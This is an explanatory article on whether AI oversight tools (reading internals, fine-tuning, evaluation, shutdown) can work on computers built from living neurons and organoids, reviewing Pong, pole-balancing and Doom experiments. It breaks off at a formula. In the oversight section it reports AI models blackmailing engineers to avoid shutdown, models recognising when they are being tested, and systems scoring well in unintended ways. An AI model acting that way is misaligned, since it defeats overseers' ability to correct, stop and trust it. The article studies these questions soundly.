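# Alignment and oversight of computers made from living neurons and brain organoids

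## How living neural computers work and what AI oversight assumes

A living neural computer uses living neurons outside any body to carry out part of a computation. Engineers grow the neurons on a chip whose electrodes can stimulate them and record their activity. Ordinary software converts a task into electrical pulses, then converts the neurons' activity into an answer or an action. Depending on the laboratory, researchers call the field wetware computing, organoid intelligence or synthetic biological intelligence. They usually call the tissue a biological neural network (BNN); a plainer name is "living network". The tissue may be a culture, a thin layer of neurons on the chip, or an organoid, a small ball of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Computing with DNA, enzymes, bacteria or fungi involves no neurons and is a separate subject.

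AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what its developers intend. Oversight is how people check whether it does, and correct or stop it when it does not. Researchers developed both for software. A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Its developers can read and change any of the numbers, copy the file, run the copy as often as they like, and switch the model off without losing anything. A living network has no such file. Whether the usual methods still work on it depends a good deal on the hardware.

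### The CL1 and its neurons

The CL1 is a self-contained unit that the Australian company Cortical Labs sells and rents out. Technicians turn cells from a person's blood or skin into stem cells, then grow neurons from these in what Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, calls "an indefinite supply" in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. A unit holds about 800,000 cortical neurons, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026), a study run from Dresden on a CL1 in Melbourne over the internet. The neurons lie on a flat array of eight square millimetres with 64 electrodes, 60 of which experimenters can use.

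Published figures differ. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, reports 200,000 neurons on each chip for some cultures. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same Dresden group, lists eight million neurons and 59 electrodes. Several independent accounts give 800,000 neurons, so the eight million is probably a tenfold error.

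Neurons on a chip have no blood supply, so the machine circulates a nutrient broth over them, with "filtration for waste products, temperature control, gas mixing, and pumps", as Kagan put it in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. Cortical Labs says the neurons can live for up to six months. After that, the owner needs a new culture, which will be a different network.

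The usual reason for building such machines is energy efficiency, because a human brain runs some 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts. The CL1 is not yet close to that efficiency. Zhou and colleagues logged the power consumption of 67 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, roughly what a whole brain uses, although each unit has under a million neurons. Nearly all of that power presumably goes to electronics and life support. The team also warns against converting these figures into operations per watt, because nobody knows how to count a neuron's operations.

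FinalSpark, a Swiss company, offers organoids instead. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes organoids about half a millimetre across, each sitting on eight electrodes, with four organoids to an array. Each organoid contains around 10,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*. FinalSpark's machine can also act on the tissue chemically, using a flash of ultraviolet light to break open molecular "cages" in the fluid and release dopamine or another signalling chemical at a chosen moment. The organoids survive for years in storage but much less time on electrodes. FinalSpark (2025) announced a lifespan of seven months on electrodes, up from a previous record of three.

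### One signal round the loop

Schottlender and colleagues gave a CL1 culture the task of telling handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Software first shrank each image from 28 by 28 pixels to a four-by-four grid by averaging the brightness within each square, and assigned each of the 16 squares to one electrode. It then sent each electrode a short burst of pulses whose spacing depended on the brightness of its square. Software that turns task information into stimulation is called the encoder.

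The stimulated neurons responded with spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, and these set off more spikes elsewhere in the culture. The chip recorded the time and electrode number of each spike it detected. Software called a decoder then turned the spikes into an answer. The best-performing version assigned the label 0 or 1 based on the timing of the earliest responses across the electrodes. The experimenters had fitted this decoder beforehand on responses to images whose labels they knew, and they did not change it afterward.

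The last step for each image was feedback, meaning stimulation or a chemical that follows an action and is meant to change later behaviour. The culture received pulses at 100 per second for a tenth of a second after a correct answer, and at five per second for four seconds after a wrong one. This choice is based on a theory that neural tissue tends to settle into activity that makes its input predictable. A session of 1,000 images took about three hours, or eleven seconds an image. The arrangement is a closed loop because each answer determines a stimulus that may alter the tissue producing the next answer.

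Zhou and colleagues, who needed a general description for a study in which cultures steered a simulated agent towards food, write the whole chain as a composition of functions:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the input, e the encoder, b the living network, d the decoder and y the output. For the digits, x is the grid of brightness values and e(x) is a table showing which electrode fires a pulse at which moment. The culture's recorded response to that table is b(e(x)), and y is the label. So far this could describe any program with three stages. The difference lies in b, whose state the authors write as θ and allow to move from one step to the next:

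θ(t) = g(i(t−1), θ(t−1))

The function g stands for the tissue's own adaptation, and i for whatever acted on the tissue in the previous step, which can be feedback, the network's own earlier activity, or nothing. The state can change even when i is nothing, so it can change while nobody is using the machine.

θ also means something different for a culture than it does in ordinary machine learning. Zhou and colleagues call a culture's θ a mathematical proxy. It covers the strengths of the connections, the layout of the wiring and the chemistry of the cells, which change at different speeds. Nobody has a list of these values, whereas a language model's θ is a list that someone can print.

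An engineer can therefore inspect most of the loop, but not the living tissue in the middle. The encoder, the decoder and the feedback rule are code. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the CL1's programming interface, which timestamps every pulse and every detected spike, can pass new spikes to the user's program 25,000 times a second, and can store the raw voltages. With that record, an engineer can reconstruct exactly what went into the tissue and what the electrodes picked up. The interface also includes a simulator that runs programs under the same ordering and timing rules as the real machine, but it is meant for testing programs and doesn't model any particular culture. Hogan and colleagues list "deterministic biological responses" among the things their software does not guarantee.

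The electrodes miss much of the neurons' activity. With 800,000 neurons and 60 usable electrodes, there are about 13,000 neurons per electrode, and each electrode detects only nearby cells. FinalSpark's platform has about 1,250 neurons per electrode, but an organoid is a solid ball and the electrodes touch it from only one side. Neither machine measures the strength of individual connections between neurons.

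Jordan and colleagues make the same point in terms of programming. Programmers of an artificial network know the rule that turns input into output, and they search for parameters that make the network's output match the output they want. With living neurons, Jordan and colleagues note, nobody can adjust the parameters individually, and the rule is unknown and keeps changing.

### Plasticity and two ways of using it

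Plasticity is lasting change in neurons and their connections, whether spontaneous or caused by activity. In one well-studied form, a connection grows stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, and by how many milliseconds. Schottlender and colleagues point out in their survey that a signal sent into a computer's living tissue conveys information and may also change the tissue, so using the network cannot be cleanly separated from modifying it.

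Artificial networks separate training from use. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it. The parameters then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, add that tissue stores information and computes in the same place, whereas a conventional computer has separate memory. Zhou and colleagues reserve the word "training" for the algorithm and use "learning" for what cultures do. The distinction is useful because a training algorithm computes the exact change to every parameter from an objective that a person picks, while a person teaching a culture picks a feedback signal and the tissue changes in a way that no one has specified.

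Experimenters can try to exploit the living network's plasticity or do without it. In closed-loop learning, they hold the encoder and decoder fixed and use feedback to alter the network, so any lasting improvement must come from changes in the tissue. In reservoir computing, the network's natural dynamics turn each input into a complicated response, and experimenters leave the network untrained and train only the decoder that reads the response.

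Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, provide a recent example without feedback. They slid a robotic touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters, translated its readings into pulses on the eight electrodes under a FinalSpark organoid, and counted the spikes at each electrode over the following half-second. They then trained a standard statistical classifier to identify the letter from those eight counts. It was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three combined, compared with under 4% for guessing.

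The two modes differ greatly in how they can be overseen. Everything that Liu and colleagues trained is in the classifier, a small file that anyone can examine, copy or roll back. After closed-loop learning, the changes an overseer would want to examine are in the living culture. Real experiments don't separate the modes so clearly. Hogan and colleagues note that structured stimulation changes neural activity even without feedback, so a reservoir may change while its decoder is being trained. In Schottlender and colleagues' digit task, the fitted decoder scored 91.9% before any feedback and the closed-loop session reached 95.6%, so most of the accuracy came from reservoir-style use. Those are also the best results from 55 sessions on a single culture. With every other kind of encoding the team tried, accuracy was lower in the closed loop, in one case falling from 85.9% before feedback to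 62.1% with it.

### Four oversight tools and the operations beneath them

*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a model's internals how it arrives at its outputs. A researcher records the model's intermediate values as it processes a sentence, looks for a pattern that corresponds to something meaningful, then alters the pattern and reruns the sentence to see whether the output changes as expected. This method relies on being able to read every parameter and intermediate value exactly, without changing the model.

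People can read a model's internals without understanding them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, opens its interpretability team's page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by conceding that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and smaller groups, is entirely about what remains unsolved. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his group has turned to judging methods by whether they help on testable tasks with today's models.

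*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, chosen to change its behaviour. It is a form of write access, since the algorithm alters the parameters directly and the developer can go back to the earlier file if the result is bad. Here too, the operation is exact but its effect is hard to predict. Anthropic had found that models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. Training on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test, but separate audits showed no gain. Training the model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut the misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also called *Teaching Claude why*,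 reports that one earlier model had blackmailed in up to 96% of trials and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. The training succeeded, but even with complete write access to its own model, Anthropic had to find out by experiment which changes would generalise.

*Evaluation* means putting a system through test situations and scoring what it does. Software testers work on a copy, so their tests don't affect the model in use. They start every trial from an identical state and can run thousands at once. Without copying and repeating, it is hard to tell whether two results differ because the situations differed or because the system changed between trials. Evaluations of language models have other problems. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes tests such as Petri, a tool with which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour,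 as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Nanda counts Anthropic's study of this evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the cases that changed his mind about what interpretability is for.

*Shutdown* means stopping the system and, for software, being able to start it again. An operator ends the process, the weights stay on disk, and a restart brings back the same model. Because the model can be restored, the operator can stop it on mere suspicion. If stopping destroyed something valuable, there would be pressure to wait for proof. Even with software, a model may try to prevent shutdown, which was the aim of the blackmail in Anthropic's scenarios.

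No software model is fully understood and controlled, so it would be unfair to hold living networks to that standard. But researchers can at least read every value in a software model and change its parameters exactly as planned, even if they can't say what the values mean or the behaviour generalises in unplanned ways. With a living network, reading and changing the state are themselves uncertain. Researchers read it through 60 electrodes and change it through stimulation, whose effect depends on how the tissue responds. They have no stored state from which to restore or copy a trained culture, and if the machine stays off long enough, its neurons die.

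### The objection that these systems are too simple

One can reasonably reply that none of this matters yet. Kagan himself warns against reading wishes into the culture that played the video game *Doom*, which he says is not "anything even as complex as an insect". In the company's video, the neuron-controlled character blundered about and died often. The culture that told 0 from 1 with 95.6% accuracy fell to 50.6% with four digits, where guessing gives 25%. Frontier AI models write working software and prove new theorems. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream computing. Alignment researchers worry about systems that can plan and can model the people who supervise them, and no published result suggests that a culture can do either. If someone connects a culture to a robot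 arm, the ordinary precautions for robot arms will do, and studying cultures takes safety researchers' time away from language models.

This seems right as a claim about present danger, but it is weaker as a reason to ignore the operations. Whether an engineer can read or copy a network's state depends mostly on what the network is made of, and adding neurons does not make it easier. If the number of electrodes stays the same, adding neurons makes reading harder, because each electrode then has to cover more cells. An oversight gap in a culture of 800,000 neurons should therefore also appear in a larger one, unless the interfaces improve faster than the tissue grows. However, small cultures offer no evidence on whether a much larger living network would form its own goals or resist correction, so claims about this rest on argument alone.

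The question is worth examining now, rather than in a decade, mainly because people can already buy or rent living neural computers. A CL1 costs $35,000 to buy or $300 a week to use remotely, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. University groups can share four of FinalSpark's organoids from $1,000 a month, and industrial customers can have their own platform, according to FinalSpark's *INSTANT ACCESS TO HUMAN NEURONS*. Cortical Labs has opened a small data centre of CL1 units in Melbourne and is building another in Singapore. Kagan presents the *Doom* program, which came out of a hackathon, as an example of what people with little experience can build in seven to ten days (Spichak, 2026, in *Biocomputing*). FinalSpark has also connected its platform to a large language model that can stimulate the organoids and run experiments for researchers.

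Companies are thus already building products that settle what such machines record and who may stimulate the tissue. These decisions will probably be easier to revise while the customers are a few dozen laboratories. Thomas Hartung, who works on organoid computing at Johns Hopkins University, told Spichak that the experiments are still very far from producing anything relevant to ethicists, although an ethicist sits in on all of his laboratory's meetings.

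## Training a living network by feedback

When a culture misreads a digit, experimenters can only send in more pulses or a chemical and rely on the cells to change in a useful way, because they cannot correct the responsible connections directly. The two most careful tests of this approach used the video game *Pong* and a pole-balancing task. In both, performance improved within minutes, but the improvement did not reliably last.

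### Gradient descent and spike timing

Developers train an artificial network by gradient descent. They pick a loss, L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want, and the program moves every parameter w a small step in whichever direction lowers L:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step, and ∂L/∂w, which backpropagation computes, is the rate at which L changes as w increases. A model with a billion parameters receives a billion corrections at each step, all calculated from the same L. The loss may be a poor description of what the developers want, but they can be sure that each correction follows from it.

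No one can do this calculation for a living network, because its connection strengths are unknown. A pulse of feedback makes some neurons fire, and the connections between them then change by biological rules. The best-studied rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. When a sending neuron fires, it releases glutamate, a signalling chemical, onto the receiving neuron's branches. Some of the glutamate attaches to NMDA receptors, channels that, as Patel and colleagues explain, open fully only if the receiving neuron is strongly excited at the same moment. If the receiving neuron fires a few milliseconds later, its spike also travels backward into the branches and provides that excitation. Calcium then flows in at that one connection and sets off chemical changes that strengthen it. If the receiving neuron fires first, its backward spike has mostly passed by the time the glutamate arrives,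 so less calcium enters and the connection weakens.

Neuroscientists often write the rule in terms of Δt, the time of the receiver's spike minus the time of the sender's:

Δw = k₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0

Δw = −k₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0

The two k values set the largest possible change. The two τ values, typically some tens of milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move further apart. L does not appear in the rule, so the rule would work the same way if the culture were connected to a game, a robot arm or nothing. Experimenters who want to use it must find pulses that happen to produce useful spike timings at useful connections, most of which their electrodes cannot detect. Other forms of plasticity act at the same time, including some that pull each cell's firing rate back towards its usual level.

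In the early 2000s, Shahaf and Marom kept stimulating a culture at a slow rate until it gave the response they wanted, and then stopped. A survey by Schottlender and colleagues credits them with the first feedback-driven learning in cultures. Chao and colleagues later trained a simulated network to steer a simulated animal into a target area. According to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, this worked only with spike-timing-dependent plasticity and a steady background of random pulses, which kept the network stable. Bakkum and colleagues then applied the same principles to living neurons. *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for learning in closed loops as limited and rigorous real-time systems as even rarer.

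### DishBrain

Their own example of a rigorous system is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. The system connected cultures of up to about a million cells to a one-player version of *Pong*, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards one wall. The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells.

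Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted spikes in two other regions of the chip. It moved the paddle up if the first region was more active and down if the second was. It also rescaled both counts, because a culture with uneven activity would otherwise keep the paddle at one edge.

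The feedback had the same rates and durations as in the later digit task. A hit triggered the brief, rapid burst on all eight electrodes at once. A miss triggered the four seconds of slower pulses, at twice the voltage and at random moments on random electrodes. After a pause of about four seconds, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The team compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the average in the remaining fifteen. There were three controls. The first was a chip with nutrient fluid but no cells. The team needed to know how well an empty chip would play because recording electrodes also pick up stimulation pulses, and an early filter had let some of these through in pilot work. The second was a culture that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and the third was a simulation in which random noise moved the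 paddle.

Over 399 sessions, only the living cultures that received stimulation improved. The t statistics were 6.15 for mouse neurons and 10.44 for human ones. If the tests compared performance within each session, dividing each statistic by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average improvement of roughly 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cultures and 0.9 for human ones. If the improvements followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the mouse sessions and a fifth of the human ones showed no improvement. Both p-values are below one in ten million, but they seem to treat every session as a separate observation, even though the 101 mouse sessions came from nine cultures and the 138 human sessions from eleven.

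The human cultures at first scored lower than the empty chips and the simulated player, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. But over the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture beat all three controls and missed fewer first balls than at the start. The result was weaker for rallies of more than three hits, where the human cultures beat only the simulated player. More paddle movement doesn't explain the gains, since the simulated player moved its paddle the most without scoring any better. Individual cultures varied a lot, and those whose activity was too lopsided between the two paddle regions did no better than the controls.

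A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses, a second received silence after a miss and then a restart, and a third received no feedback, so the ball bounced off the back wall and carried on. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved over a session. Silence gave better scores than no feedback, but by a smaller margin than the pulses did. Kagan and colleagues call the conclusion tentative because the groups also differed in the stimulation they received, and they propose a test with stimulation that does not depend on how the culture plays. They did not randomise the sessions or blind the people running them. They also did not find robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures appeared to relearn the game each session.

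### Why random pulses might teach

The choice of random pulses comes from the free energy principle, a theory that Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors, developed. According to the theory, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as though it had a statistical model of what causes its inputs. It changes so as to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

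Here o is the input and p(o) is its probability under the model. The first term, called surprise, is large when the input is unlikely. The letter s stands for the hidden causes of the input, such as the position of a ball, and q(s) is the system's current estimate of them. D measures the gap between that estimate and the best one the model allows, given the input. Because D is never negative, F is at least as large as the surprise, so a system that keeps F low also keeps surprise low.

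The system can lower F by improving its estimate, which shrinks D, or by acting so that more predictable inputs arrive, which shrinks the first term. Better estimates help little against random pulses, so a culture that follows the principle should come to avoid them by hitting the ball.

To test this, the team measured the entropy of the neurons' responses as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random pulses, as the theory predicts. But when the team adjusted for the number of spikes, silence after a miss raised entropy more than random pulses did, even though the cultures learned less from silence. Kagan and colleagues respond that the unpredictability of the input need not match the unpredictability of the neurons' activity. They describe the findings as supportive but not conclusive.

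A simpler explanation is that rapid pulses after a hit strengthen whichever connections were just active, while random pulses after a miss disrupt them. Useful patterns would then last longer than useless ones, without the culture needing a model of anything. The paper also mentions this explanation and suggests that it may be the mechanism behind the free energy account. The experiment doesn't show whether unpredictability matters, because the pulses after a miss were random but also stronger and forty times as long as those after a hit. A comparison with strong, regular pulses after each miss would have helped to answer this.

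### The dispute over "sentience"

Thirty neuroscientists objected in the same journal to the claim in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists as legitimate and challenged the central claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. When the paper came out, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones commented for the Science Media Centre (2022). She liked the work but called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

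Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They deny trying to oversell the work or create controversy, and say they meant their terms in a deflationary sense. In the literature on the free energy principle, "surprise" is a measure of improbability and "beliefs" are probability distributions, and they had defined "sentience" as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They point out that researchers have catalogued at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their usage. They concede that their introduction left out earlier work the critics had identified, and propose that papers in the field include glossaries.

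The reply shows that the paper is consistent, but the definition is so broad that a thermostat that learns a household's routine might meet it. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, avoids the word for this reason. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he notes that some people use it for mere responsiveness, with DishBrain as his example, while others use it for experiences that feel good or bad, about which the *Pong* data provide no evidence.

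For alignment, "goal-directed" is the more important term in the paper. Longer rallies alone do not show that a culture has a goal. Other researchers have reported learning in *Pong* even from hydrogels, water-filled polymers with no cells. The pole-balancing team cites that result as a reason for strong controls and careful interpretation. Schottlender and colleagues describe DishBrain as showing "learning-like adaptation", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

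### Balancing a pole

Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz chose a harder task and used software to search for the feedback to give. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, they used organoids from mouse stem cells to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged to the top. The cart has to keep moving to stop the pole from falling, so a brief lapse in control ends the attempt.

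The team first recorded each organoid at rest to find individual neurons, then sent 50 pulses to each neuron and noted which others responded within 18 milliseconds. They used these responses to pick two neurons that would receive pulses at a rate set by the pole's angle, and two whose firing would push the cart left or right. They set aside another five to twelve for training. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the organoid's average time over the last five attempts was lower than its average over the last twenty, it received a burst of rapid pulses at some of its training neurons. It received no training pulses while balancing the pole.

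In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose which pair of neurons to pulse, favouring pairs whose stimulation had tended to precede improvement in that organoid. Organoids trained in cycles of about fifteen minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them. A cycle counted as proficient if at least one attempt in ten lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold that the team took from the top 1% of results by its best random controller. The team's preprint of December 2024 gives these results:

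| Feedback after a decline | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Pulses to five randomly chosen neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Pulses to a pair chosen by the algorithm, in alternation with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Pulses to a pair chosen by the algorithm, in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The paper has since appeared in *Cell Reports*. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the published rates as 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. That comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the 46% comes from organoids that received adaptive feedback continuously, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem*, while the random cycles in the preprint alternated with other conditions. When adaptive feedback also alternated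 with other conditions, 21 of 92 cycles were proficient, compared with three of 68 for random feedback. That gap is still large and unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001).

The cause of the gap is less certain. The random condition pulsed five neurons and the adaptive one pulsed two, so the conditions differed in the number of neurons pulsed as well as in how the software chose them. Randomly chosen pairs would have been a cleaner control. The team also switched to different input and output neurons whenever an organoid failed to balance the pole for ten seconds in its first cycle, so the rates apply to promising configurations and would presumably be lower without that step.

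After the 45-minute rest, performance fell back to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks lasting improvement will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning.

### Dopamine as a reward

In an animal, dopamine helps determine which connections change. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain, a connection that was active in the last second or so can strengthen if dopamine arrives, and without dopamine it may stay as it was. This lets a reward reinforce whatever the animal has just done. Neither the *Pong* cultures nor the pole-balancing organoids had such a system.

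FinalSpark's platform can release dopamine with a flash of light, and a program can trigger the flash when an organoid gives the desired response. Jordan and colleagues' paper on the platform shows that the equipment can deliver dopamine under a program's control, but it does not report an organoid learning a task this way. The argument that dopamine would train organoids better than electrical pulses is therefore still based on its effects in animals.

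Using light to release dopamine gives good control over timing but less over location. An electrode excites the cells around it, while dopamine spreads through the fluid to any cell with the right receptors. Which connections change then depends on which were recently active, including through spontaneous activity unrelated to the task. The experimenter also still has to write the rule for when the light flashes, and a badly chosen rule will reward the wrong behaviour even though dopamine is a natural brain chemical.

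### What the feedback rewards

In all these experiments, several steps separate the designer's goal from the tissue. The designer wants the ball hit or the pole kept upright. Software turns this goal into a score, a rule turns the score into pulses or dopamine, and those alter the timing of spikes, which alters connections. Alignment researchers are familiar with failures at the first step, because AI systems often score well in ways their developers did not intend. The later steps are the least understood part of the process in tissue, whereas in software they are dependable because gradient descent pushes towards a lower loss.

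If the free energy account is right, a DishBrain culture is under pressure to make its input predictable, and hitting the ball is one way to do this. Critics of the theory have pointed out that the least surprising place to be is a dark, silent room. A culture could achieve something similar by weakening the connections that carry the disruptive pulses onward, so that a miss no longer disturbs most of the network. The neurons next to an electrode would probably still respond to the high-voltage pulses, but their neighbours could become less responsive to them. Average firing stayed steady throughout play, so the cultures did not go quiet, but a more selective loss of sensitivity would be harder to detect. If the plainer explanation is right, and pulses only stabilise or disrupt recent activity, the culture isn't pursuing anything and will retain any pattern that happened to precede a hit,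 whether or not the pattern helped.

The pole experiment shows a small, harmless gap between goal and score. The score was the time before the pole fell, with no penalty for leaning or wobbling. A well-trained organoid swung back and forth around a balancing point slightly off centre, which scored as highly as the steady upright balance an observer might expect. The trigger for feedback was tied more loosely to the goal, because it depended on a decline relative to recent attempts. If an organoid got worse and stayed worse, the twenty-attempt average would soon fall to the new level, and poor performance would no longer reliably trigger the training pulses.

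The reinforcement learning algorithm is the part of this experiment that most resembles the pursuit of a goal. It works on the organoid's changing responses by recording which stimulation has worked and using that record to choose the next. An engineer can read the full record, which helps with oversight, but it lists only which pairs of neurons were stimulated before one organoid improved, not why it improved.

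### Whether feedback could teach a rule

Developers of language models train them to refuse some requests and to avoid lying. Experimenters might be able to teach a culture to refuse in the narrowest sense, but ordinary software could block forbidden requests more reliably. They would designate one output region as "no", add a distinctive pulse pattern to every forbidden request, and follow any other response to that pattern with random pulses. This might work for a while, because feedback can alter how a network responds to a pattern. But software would have to recognise the forbidden requests to mark them, so it could block them itself without the culture.

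Honesty is even harder to train. Training a system to report what it believes requires evidence of its beliefs that is independent of its reports. Developers of language models also struggle to get this evidence, though they can at least search the model's internal numerical values for it. Nobody has identified anything in a culture of neurons that would count as a belief about a topic. An experimenter could reward correct answers, but this would train the culture for accuracy rather than honesty, and only on questions whose answers the experimenter already knows.

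A rule also has to cover cases that did not come up in training. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, practice in giving ethical advice, which works through language, generalised well, but drills on cases similar to the test generalised poorly. Feedback to a living network is closer to those drills, because it can only attach consequences to particular responses to particular pulses.

The network also gets little feedback. In *Pong*, the pulses and pause after each miss lasted about eight seconds, so a 20-minute session could fit at most 150 rounds of feedback, each indicating only that the paddle had missed. A safeguard taught this way could also disappear in under an hour if it faded as fast as the pole-balancing skill did.

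People learn rules using neurons, so these limits needn't apply to every possible living network. But a child who learns not to lie has language, years of memory, and a wish for other people's approval, all of which present cultures and organoids lack.

### Human neurons and human values

Some people hope that a computer made of human brain cells would be safer than a software AI because it would share human values. The closest published argument is in a forum post, *Biological superintelligence*, which says that a superhuman mind built like a human brain would avoid the alignment problem entirely if it arrived before artificial general intelligence. The post lists four routes to such a mind: detailed software copies of individual brains, implants that extend a living brain, coarser simulations of the brain, and whole brains enlarged or improved by genetic engineering.

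Organoids are not on the list, apparently because the post's definition requires "a functional architecture that closely resembles that of the natural human brain", whether or not the material is organic. An uploaded mind meets this requirement even though it has no cells. An organoid has brain cells but little of the architecture, so even if everything in the post is correct, its argument gives no reason to expect human values from an organoid.

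In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes gives a reason to think the architecture matters. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns over a lifetime. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, aversion to pain, and the social instincts that he thinks much of human morality comes from. The second part supplies the rewards that train the first. If he is right, a human cortex paired with different drives would learn to want different things, and cortical tissue in a dish has no drives except those the experimenters' feedback provides.

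Other researchers agree at least that goals come largely from outside the cortex. The *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by specialists on the cerebellum and the regions it works with, describes the cortex as learning by practice, while loops through the basal ganglia learn which goals are worth pursuing. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, an early study in this field, lists the lack of behavioural drives as one advantage of working with cultures. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the pole study, told UC Santa Cruz that the study's organoids had "no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain, no goals to pursue".

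The experiments also don't support the hope that human neurons would bring human values with them. Human cultures performed slightly better than mouse cultures at *Pong*, but both received the same feedback and both moved towards longer rallies. Nothing about the human cells suggests that they would resist if someone reversed the feedback so that hits brought the random pulses. Human values also depend on upbringing, and some people with both a human brain and a human upbringing still do terrible things.

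The argument from missing regions may weaken as the technology improves. Kagan and colleagues note in their 2025 review that laboratories can already grow dopamine-producing and hypothalamic neurons from stem cells, and can join organoids of different regions into assembloids. Haussler's suggestion for making learning last could also weaken the argument. A network assembled from such tissue might eventually have its own drives, but not necessarily human ones. In a person, the hypothalamus responds to the body's blood sugar, temperature and hormones, and social instincts presumably develop in the company of other people. Nobody can predict what tissue without those inputs would make the rest of the network do.

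## Telling whether the neurons or the software learned

When a living neural computer gets better at a task, the improvement may come from its encoder, its tissue or its decoder. An overseer needs to know which before choosing a method, because the usual software methods work for the encoder and decoder but may not work for the tissue. Otherwise, a company could audit its decoder thoroughly while the tissue made the decisions, or regulators could worry about the goals of a culture that only passes signals along.

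The DishBrain team kept the encoder and decoder fixed, which left fewer possible explanations for the longer rallies. Some newer systems train the software too. The best-known of these is the 2026 program that played *Doom*.

### How the *Doom* player works

Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the program with Cortical Labs and published the code and his notes as *doom-neuron*. Accounts of the demonstration differ on the number of neurons, but the right figure is about 200,000. Tom's Hardware, in its report on the company's video, and Scientific American both give that number. Scientific American adds that a unit can hold about 800,000, so the larger figure is its capacity. Smithsonian Magazine also uses 800,000 for the earlier *Pong* cultures, which may have added to the confusion.

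At each step of the game, the encoder, an artificial neural network, receives the screen image and measurements such as the distance to nearby walls. For each group of electrodes, it sets a pulse rate between 4 and 40 per second and a current between 1 and 2.5 microamps. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the spikes that follow. The decoder turns the counts into a score for each of 54 combined actions, such as moving forward while turning left and firing. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Brian Buntz, 2026) quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". The comment refers to the unit's own electronics, since the encoder and decoder run on a separate computer.

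The decoder is linear:

z = Ws + c

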